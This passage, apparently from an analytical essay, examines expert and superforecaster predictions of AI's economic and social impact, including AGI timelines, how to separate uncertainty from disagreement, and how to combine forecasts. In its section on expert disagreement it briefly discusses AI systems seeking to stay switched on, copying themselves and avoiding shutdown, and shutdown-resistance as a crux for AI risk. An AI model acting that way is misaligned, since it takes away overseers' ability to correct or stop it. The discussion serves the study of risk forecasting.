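The main argument for low answers is that bottlenecks would limit AI's impact. One panellist gave the example that if world trade grew enormously, a narrow place in the Suez or Panama Canal would become far more costly. The economy may contain thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody notices until everything around them speeds up. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process a hundred times faster and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process takes 0.9/100 + 0.1, or about 11%, of the time it took before, which makes it only about nine times faster.

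The time needed to test and approve drugs could limit AI's impact on medicine by 2040. According to background data that LEAP gave its panel, drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trials to approval. On that schedule, a drug that AI designs in 2031, however quickly, would be approved too late to count towards AI's impact by 2040. Some panellists answered that simulations could streamline the trials and that regulators can move much faster in a crisis. Sceptics also named energy and chips as limits, but some who expected rapid progress replied that competing companies and governments would spend whatever was needed to remove them.

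The bottleneck argument seems strongest against level 10. A ninefold gain across much of the economy would still be a very large change, so someone who fully accepts the argument could consistently choose level 8. To choose level 6, they would also have to believe that the slow parts make up most of what matters.

Panellists also disagreed about how fast people will adopt AI. Those with high forecasts observed that it is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. One sceptic replied that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, computers took about 25, and the internet took 15 to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change lives. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI will have had 18 years by the end of 2040. That would have been long enough for the integrated circuit but not for computers or the internet.

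This comparison depends mostly on the start date, though. The expert who compared AI with the printing press said it had been building up for 50 years and was only now taking off. Counting from 50 years ago, even the slowest of these precedents leaves AI ample time. Recent sales also favour the faster view. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by December. But sales are an imperfect measure of adoption, since a firm can pay for AI long before reorganising its work around it.

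Some sceptics accepted that AI would spread quickly but doubted that it would reach the top levels, which they thought also required changes to politics, regulation and culture. One expert disagreed and thought AI would force such changes. This expert argued that the Industrial Revolution helped to bring in capitalism, and that a technology that can replace human labour in most fields might push societies towards a different economic system, which would make AI a 9. Most panellists with low forecasts questioned whether ordinary people would gain enough for that to happen. One of them listed better games, cheaper goods and a robot to clean the house, and asked how AI would deliver better, cheaper healthcare.

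Events since then haven't settled this part of the argument. Todd finds that AI's abilities grew faster than almost everyone forecast, but that large effects on growth and employment had not appeared by October 2026. People who believe in bottlenecks would have predicted this, but so did Todd, who expects far more from AI and had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Their predictions will differ only later, when firms have had time to build their work around the new systems.

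### How the forecasts fit with the dates for AGI

In the same spring 2026 wave, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. Its full definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes this demanding, because one occupation in which people still did better could delay AGI for years after AI had overtaken them in all the others. The exact threshold is also somewhat uncertain, because a footnote in the institute's announcement describes AGI as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but doing so on most tasks may be easier than succeeding in every occupation.

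Panellists gave dates on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely, so multiplying their probabilities for each date by 0.8 gives the overall probabilities.

| By the year | Median expert's probability, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Implied overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
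| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies a 40% chance by that year. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

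A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at level 9 or above must think AI could have that impact without AGI. Even if AGI were certain to produce such an impact in time, it would account for only 20 of the 35 percentage points. The other 15 must come from futures without AGI, which have a probability of 80%. The forecaster therefore gives AI about a 19% chance (15/80) of mattering as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution even if AGI doesn't arrive. But AGI wouldn't be certain to have this impact by 2040, since a system that appeared in 2039 would have little time to change anything. If AGI produced a level 9 impact by 2040 only half the time, the chance without AGI would rise to 25/80, or 31%.

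This view is coherent. AI could transform science and still not count as AGI under LEAP's definition because it remained worse than good professionals at a few desk jobs. Robots could change physical work, which the definition excludes. Panellists might also take years to agree that AGI exists, and the system they were arguing about could have large effects in the meantime.

But the whole gap could also arise because the institute reports the 35% as a mean and the AGI figures as medians. Five experts might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, and all believe that AI will reach level 9 by then if and only if AGI arrives. Their median for AGI would be 20%, and their mean for level 9 or above would be 35%. These figures almost exactly match LEAP's, though none of the five experts gives any chance to a new Industrial Revolution without AGI.

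The announcement gives only medians for the AGI question, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The mean of the AGI answers would help, as would asking LEAP's panel how likely a level 9 impact by 2040 is, both if AGI has arrived by 2035 and if it hasn't.

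## How to read the spread of answers

A panel's mean and median can be as far apart as 35% and 20% only if its members disagree. A panel's forecast can also be vague when its members agree, because each of them may be unsure. If experts disagree, some of them probably know or assume something the others don't, and a reader can try to find out what. But if they all give the same wide range, asking one more expert won't help much.

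A survey that asks only for single figures can't separate uncertainty from disagreement. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) measured both in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give probabilities for a range of outcomes as well as single figures. LEAP's quantile questions make it possible to measure both for AI forecasts.

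### Splitting the variance

Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, then average the curves into what they call a pooled distribution. It gives the probability of each outcome if we pick an expert at random and then draw from that expert's distribution.

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcome. The law of total variance splits the variance of the pooled distribution in two:

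Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *F*)] + Var(E[*X* | *F*])

Here *X* is the outcome and *F* is a forecaster picked at random. E[Var(*X* | *F*)] is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which measures uncertainty. Var(E[*X* | *F*]) is the variance of their mean forecasts, which measures disagreement. For example, suppose one forecaster expects 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points and another expects 20% with a standard deviation of 5. Uncertainty contributes (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. Each mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so disagreement contributes 5² = 25. The total variance is 42, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

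The median forecast from LEAP's experts is that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points, so its variance is 22² = 484. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of that variance (about 257) to experts' own uncertainty and 47% (about 227) to disagreement between experts. Taking square roots gives a standard deviation of about 16 points for a typical expert's own distribution and about 15 for the experts' mean forecasts. These don't add up to 22 because only variances add.

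The split limits how much we could gain by finding the right expert. If we learned whose distribution to trust, the standard deviation would fall on average from 22 points to about 16, narrowing the forecast by only about a quarter.

On this question, disagreement accounts for more of the spread at longer horizons. For 2025 the standard deviation was only 5.7 points, and uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. Between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts, the uncertainty part grows from about 4.6 points to 16, and the disagreement part from about 3.4 to 15. The experts held fairly similar views of how much people were already using AI at work, but their forecasts for later years differed more.

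Across all the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, individual experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. Among the US public, the figures are 37% and 63%. Members of the public therefore disagree with one another more, relative to their own uncertainty, than experts do.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where LEAP didn't ask for any figures, and the variance depends heavily on how that half is spread. Murphy and colleagues fill the gap with standard curves and warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, shows that fitted curves can badly misrepresent individual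 answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the curve that earlier analysts had fitted gave 99.98%. More flexible curves made little difference to the survey's overall results, but a variance split is more sensitive to the tails than a median is, so it would be unwise to read anything into the difference between 49% and 51%.

### Three ranges for one forecast

For work hours in 2030, LEAP publishes three ranges, and all of them could pass for "the experts' range".

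| Range | How LEAP calculates it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 9–30% | The middle half of the experts' median forecasts | Disagreement |
| 9–28% | The median of the experts' 25th percentile forecasts and the median of their 75th percentile forecasts | Uncertainty |
| 7.3–34.6% | The middle half of the pooled distribution | Both |

The range of 9–30% would shrink to a point if all the experts had the same median, however unsure they were.

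The range of 9–28% roughly indicates how unsure a typical expert is, but it can mislead because LEAP takes the median of the experts' lower quartiles separately from the median of their upper quartiles. Suppose two confident experts give quartiles of 5–10% and 25–30%, and an unsure one gives 5–30%. The median lower quartile is 5% and the median upper quartile is 30%, so the panel looks very unsure, although two of the three experts gave ranges only 5 points wide. The median width of the experts' own ranges would avoid this problem, and Murphy and colleagues plan to report figures of that kind.

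The pooled range of 7.3–34.6% is the widest because it includes both kinds of spread. It is a little over 27 points wide, while the other two ranges are 21 and 19. If widths combined exactly as standard deviations do, the pooled range would be √(21² + 19²), or about 28 points wide. It extends further above 18% than below it because the share can't fall below zero and some experts think it could go very high.

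None of these three ranges is a confidence interval for the outcome. A 50% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value half the time, and nobody yet knows how often LEAP's ranges capture it. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption about how firms will use AI, the true figure could fall outside all three.

LEAP publishes some confidence intervals, which show how precisely it measured the panel's average opinion. In 2025, experts expected on average that 23% of the panel would vote in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The 95% confidence interval for that average was 22.1% to 23.7%, while the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%. Recruiting ten times as many experts would narrow the confidence interval further, but it wouldn't tell us anything more about 2030.

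The experts' forecasts for drug discovery are much further apart. LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The experts' median answer was 25%, but a quarter of them said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. The pooled range is 8.4% to 53.8%, and disagreement accounts for 52% of the variance. The median superforecaster said 45%. A health minister who heard only the experts' median would not know that many of the experts expect AI to remain a minor source of new drugs, while many others expect it to be the main one.

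Disagreement among the experts makes up an even larger share of the variance in the drug forecasts for 2027 and 2030, at 59%. This is odd, because most drugs that regulators could approve by then must already have been in trials when the panel answered. The definition of an eligible drug may be partly responsible. A drug counts if companies developed it with significant use of AI, in a process that would probably not have happened without the AI available after 2022. Two experts who expect the same approvals could easily disagree about which drugs meet that test.

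### Yes-or-no events

For an event that either happens or doesn't, each forecaster gives a single probability *p*, and the law of total variance becomes:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

where *p̄* is the mean probability. Suppose half of a panel gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 90%. The mean is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is uncertainty and 0.16 is disagreement. If the whole panel says 50%, the mean and the total variance are the same, but all of the variance is uncertainty.

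If we had to place one bet today and trusted every panellist equally, we should treat the two panels alike, but for most other purposes we should treat them differently. The outcome will greatly surprise half the members of the split panel, so it is worth paying someone to find out why they disagree, and delaying a decision that can wait. More discussion among members of the unanimous panel is unlikely to help because they already agree. The split panel's median is also less stable. If the panel has an odd number of members, its median is either 10% or 90%, and one person changing sides could move it from one to the other.

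The same two narratives about AI can leave experts individually uncertain or divided among themselves. One LEAP expert wrote of feeling torn "between competing narratives", in which AI is either overhyped or about to upset humanity's belief that its intelligence is unique. If everyone on a panel felt this way, they would each be very uncertain but would disagree little. If each of them picked a favourite narrative instead, they would be less uncertain and disagree more, even though they had learned nothing new about AI.

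LEAP's experts were fairly split in 2025 on the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, but a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI solved one in September 2026. That result favours a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by 2.7 to 1, which is a reason to give the first forecaster more weight next time, but not to ignore the second.

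The variance split works poorly for rare events because it measures distance in percentage points. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%, they differ by a factor of 100 and would probably want very different policies. Yet their disagreement makes up only about 5% of the combined variance. Almost all the rest comes from the second forecaster's own uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. For small probabilities, the ratio between high and low answers is a better guide to disagreement.

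### Ways to combine the answers

The invented panel of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60% has a median of 5% and a mean of 17.6%. Another common way to combine probabilities is the geometric mean of odds. We convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability, which is about 7.7%.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers.

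| Method | Original panel | Lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% | Highest answer rises from 60% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 17.6% | 17.4% | 24.6% |

Neither change affects the median, so it is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or strategic. It is especially useful for quantities with no upper limit. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some researchers estimated how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to 784,000 years.

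Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so no single answer can distort their mean that badly, and the mean remains the right figure for a reader who trusts all the panellists equally. But it hardly distinguishes a low answer from a very low one. Adamczewski points out that the mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that cutting the lower answer tenfold, to 0.1%, only reduces the mean to 5.05%. The same change reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

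The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether you apply new evidence before or after combining the forecasts. Suppose a report leads all five panellists to triple their odds of disaster. The geometric mean of their odds triples too, and the combined probability rises from 7.7% to 20%. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. Averaging the five revised probabilities gives 29%, but averaging the original probabilities to get 17.6% and then tripling the odds gives 39%.

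All this assumes that people mean their extreme answers literally. Someone who writes 0.01% may only mean "very unlikely", and one panellist who answers 0% reduces the geometric mean to 0% whatever everyone else says. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean on AI Impacts' data because many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Analysts can replace very low and very high answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoffs they choose. In that survey, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean that treated every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%.

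Adamczewski summarized the answers using the median, though he says he had very low confidence that it was better than the mean. He was much surer that a summary should show uncertainty and disagreement separately. To show uncertainty, he estimated that the median AI researcher in 2023 thought it 20% likely that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. To show disagreement, he gave the range for the middle half of the researchers' probabilities for 2048, which ran from 1% to 60%. More surveys should report their results this way, since it takes only a couple of sentences.

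### Why an average of good forecasts can be a bad forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that the average of several well-calibrated forecasts is never well calibrated if the forecasts differ. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 100%.

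For example, suppose half of all new drugs work, and two analysts each run an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Both analysts are well calibrated, so each gives a drug an 80% chance of working if her test is positive and 20% if it is negative. When both tests are positive, the average forecast is 80%. But two positive tests are stronger evidence than one, and the chance that the drug works is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. The average is too cautious because it is the same as the forecast from a single positive test. The median and the geometric mean of odds also give 80%.

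If both analysts had read the same test result, 80% would have been correct. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and people who study AI read many of the same papers. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through a curve that corrects its calibration. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes how to estimate the curve from data. This requires past forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasts about 2040 don't yet have.

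Averaging whole distributions causes a similar problem. *Forecast combinations* warns that it increases the variance, and *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) reports that the pool becomes more underconfident as the forecasters' means move apart. This happens because the pool adds the forecasters' disagreement to the uncertainty they already expressed (the law of total variance). If every LEAP expert's distribution for work hours were well calibrated, the pooled one would be too wide. If the experts are overconfident, as people often are, the extra width may help or may still not be enough. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts, so it is safer to use it as a description of expert opinion.

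Averaging the quantiles instead produces a narrower result. If one expert's middle half runs from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 50%, the averaged quantiles run from 25% to 35%. This preserves the experts' typical uncertainty but removes their disagreement, and it puts half the probability in a range that neither thinks likely. The pooled distribution would have two separate humps. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton et al., 2023) considers both methods for infectious disease forecasts and suggests that the better choice depends on the context. LEAP's 9–28% range for work hours comes from a version of quantile averaging that uses medians instead of means.

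### When the tail should decide

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss if the disaster in the invented panel's forecasts happened. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 10%. The panel's median of 5% and geometric mean of 7.7% are below that threshold, but its mean of 17.6% is well above it. The decision therefore depends on how much weight the government gives to the two most worried panellists.

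An organization should take the forecasters in the tail seriously if they gave reasons that the others haven't answered, and more seriously still if the loss they predict would be permanent. It can mostly ignore the tail if the decision is easy to reverse, or if overestimating and underestimating the risk would do about equal harm. A school choosing which AI software to license for a year can use the median forecast and choose again next year.

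When forecasters predict a quantity, the tail that matters usually begins at some threshold. An electricity company, for example, wants to know how likely demand is to exceed what its network can carry, and the median forecast doesn't give that probability. LEAP's usual three quantiles don't help much either if the threshold is well above the 75th percentile, because the estimate would depend mostly on the shape of the curve fitted to them. Asking forecasters directly for the probability of crossing the threshold is better.

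LEAP asks directly about global catastrophes, and for these questions the choice of forecasters can matter more than the method of averaging their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 with the 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades estimated by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The disagreement is larger than the difference between these figures, because extinction is a much narrower outcome. Even if a minister treats the two outcomes as the same and gives Amodei's figure only a tenth of the weight, the average is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.3%, more than twice the experts' estimate.

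### Where the disagreement comes from

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that experts divide by profession, with economists doubting AI and people in the industry believing in it. They compared every pair of their four expert groups on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

The excess of 12 doesn't mean much, because many of the comparisons involve the same people answering the same question for different years or quantiles. But each group has only 68 to 119 members, so the tests could easily miss modest differences. The results do make it unlikely that there is a large gap between professions across the whole survey. Most of the disagreement must then be within professions, such as among economists or among engineers.

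Panellists' written reasons suggest that many of them draw opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert thought that what had happened since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another, looking at almost the same period, called the progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. More data of the same kind might not settle their disagreement.

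Experts might also disagree about risk because some of them don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people in AI, two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random.

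Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

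The respondents' beliefs also clustered. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that people could switch it off and that others exaggerate the dangers, while those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to worry about catastrophe. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought the risks were overstated. Some people evidently hold both views, which is reasonable because an exaggerated risk can still deserve attention.

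Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers knew the concepts much better and were far more worried than the other participants. They made up only 9% of the sample and mostly came from one fellowship programme, so a handful of people may account for part of the correlation. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and people interested in the subject may have been the most likely to reply.

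The reading passages were a more direct test because they could reduce respondents' ignorance. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

An earlier project gave people far more time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median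 estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that even these small changes weren't due to the project's arguments. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap that remained. How the final estimates are combined makes a large difference. The mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

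The participants also searched for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would be expected to change their estimates the most. The answers were usually due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Such a small effect is less surprising given how strong the evidence would have to be. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, and few single findings are that decisive.

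Much of the two groups' disagreement about this century was about timing rather than how capable AI would eventually become. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

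The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical argument help much with forecasting. The concerned group observed that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Both observations are true, and no result due by 2030 will settle which is the better guide to AI.

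The project can't show how common these differences are among experts, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their strong disagreement. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped to find the concerned participants. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If members of a panel follow one another, which may be sensible when their peers are well informed, eleven similar answers contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

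## What the forecasts say about the economy, health and daily life

An electricity company can plan around a share of demand and a finance ministry around a growth rate, but neither can plan around a phrase like "a technology of the century". Karger and colleagues collected numerical forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 27 AI industry employees, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Participants first forecast what they expected to happen, then what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

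### Growth

All the groups have similar overall forecasts for the next few years. They differ more about the late 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | Overall, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
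| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| US public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow, so the economists' forecast of 2.5% may reflect a larger effect from AI than its closeness to the recent rate suggests. Of nine other forecasts for the late 2020s, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is higher than the economists'. Two forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

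If AI progress is slow, the economists forecast 2.0% for the late 2020s, in line with the official figures, so AI seems to account for most of the extra half a percentage point. They also forecast 2.0% for the late 2040s if progress is slow, but that is higher than the official figures. Part of the gap in the late 2040s must therefore come from a more optimistic view of the economy in general.

The median forecast among economists and AI industry and policy staff combined is about 4% annual economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. The US economy grew about that fast in the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973. No group's median comes near the 30% a year that some writers on explosive growth discuss. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside each question.

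### Would GDP reveal a new electricity?

Small differences in growth add up. The table below compares 15 years of growth at a 2% baseline, at the economists' overall rate, and at the 4% rate.

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years (start = 100) | Extra output compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 135 | – |
| 2.5% | 145 | 8% |
| 4% | 180 | 34% |

At 2.5% growth, the economy reaches the same size a little under four years earlier than it otherwise would, and at 4% growth it does so almost 15 years earlier.

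An extra 8% could be about right even for a technology that matters as much as electricity. When economists explained why very capable AI would add only modestly to growth, they most often said that adoption is slow and uneven. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. If AI follows the same course, it could be at level 8 on the impact scale in 2040 with most of its effect on output still to come.

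The baseline of 2% growth a year is also misleading, because this historical trend already includes the effects of major inventions such as electricity, cars and the internet. An equally important new technology might only keep growth from slowing.

The computer boom of the late 1990s is a useful comparison because Silver puts the internet at level 8 too. The boom arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and roughly as much by 2050. On this measure, their forecasts fit the "technology of the century" label better than the headline growth rate suggests.

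GDP also leaves out much of what people get from cheap or free services. In wave 10 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much the average US chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert forecast about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Chatbots could therefore become far more valuable to their users with little effect on GDP. But people couldn't spend these sums. A minority of heavy users also pulls the average up, and similar experiments in 2019 valued search engines at $17,530 a year, more than a fifth of the median household's income.

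Growth of 4% for 15 years would be much harder to overlook, though economists would still argue about how much of it to credit to AI.

### Jobs, incomes and wealth

The economists expect AI to push people out of the labour force more than into unemployment. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. Even with rapid progress, the economists expect an unemployment rate of only 6% in 2050, while AI industry and policy staff expect 8%. The unemployment rate would not show most of the change because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

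Labour force participation would fall without AI too, since the population is ageing. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios. From 62% in early 2026, the rate is forecast to fall 2.8 points by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 7 points if it is rapid. The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the paper rounds to 10 million lost jobs. This difference is 60% of the fall under rapid progress, although the abstract calls it "roughly half". The calculation assumes that slow AI progress displaces almost nobody and that the two scenarios differ only in AI progress.

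Participation could also fall much further than the medians suggest. In the economists' pooled distribution, it has a one-in-seven chance of falling below 45% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. At today's population, that would mean at least 46 million fewer people in the labour force.

Economists expect those who still work to do different jobs. If AI progress is rapid, they expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force by 2050, and blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%. More surprisingly, they expect white-collar jobs to keep their share of about a fifth, even though AI in this scenario outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Superforecasters expect that share to fall to 16%.

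The economists expect the typical household to get little of the extra growth from rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, they forecast that the US economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, but the median household's real income would be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. These figures come from separate questions, but other answers support the same conclusion.

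| Economists' median forecast | Latest figure when surveyed | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in the late 1930s. Superforecasters are less convinced that AI would widen the wealth gap, and expect the richest tenth to hold 75% in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly.

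The public and the economists differ much more on policy than in their forecasts. A federal job guarantee is supported by 57% of the public but 14% of the economists, who prefer retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them support.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly disagree about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this by applying the law of total variance to scenarios as well as forecasters, and concluded that most of the disagreement is about AI's effects.

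| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 80.3% | 60.2% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A quarter of economists give rapid progress a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. But the median economist expects growth in the late 2020s to be only 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. For an economist who expects that difference, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth, even if all of the added probability comes from the slow scenario. Economists' growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differ by much more, with the middle half running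 from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The result would be different if people expected AI to have larger effects. An example in the paper's appendix has two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of around 2% otherwise. In this example, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues could be right about economists.

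Their method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those is more likely appear to disagree about economic effects. This probably matters little for growth in the late 2020s, because moderate progress adds only 0.6 points to the median forecast. The problem is bigger for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, and two economists who agree about 2030 may have very different ideas of what AI will be able to do 20 years later. Some of the 39.7% for participation is probably disagreement about AI's progress after 2030.

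A comparison with LEAP supports the main finding, though. When LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the original survey. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth in the late 2020s was 2.5%. The economists' own uncertainty contributes more to the variance in that forecast than their disagreements do, since resolving all of those disagreements would remove less than a fifth of it.

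### Electricity and companionship

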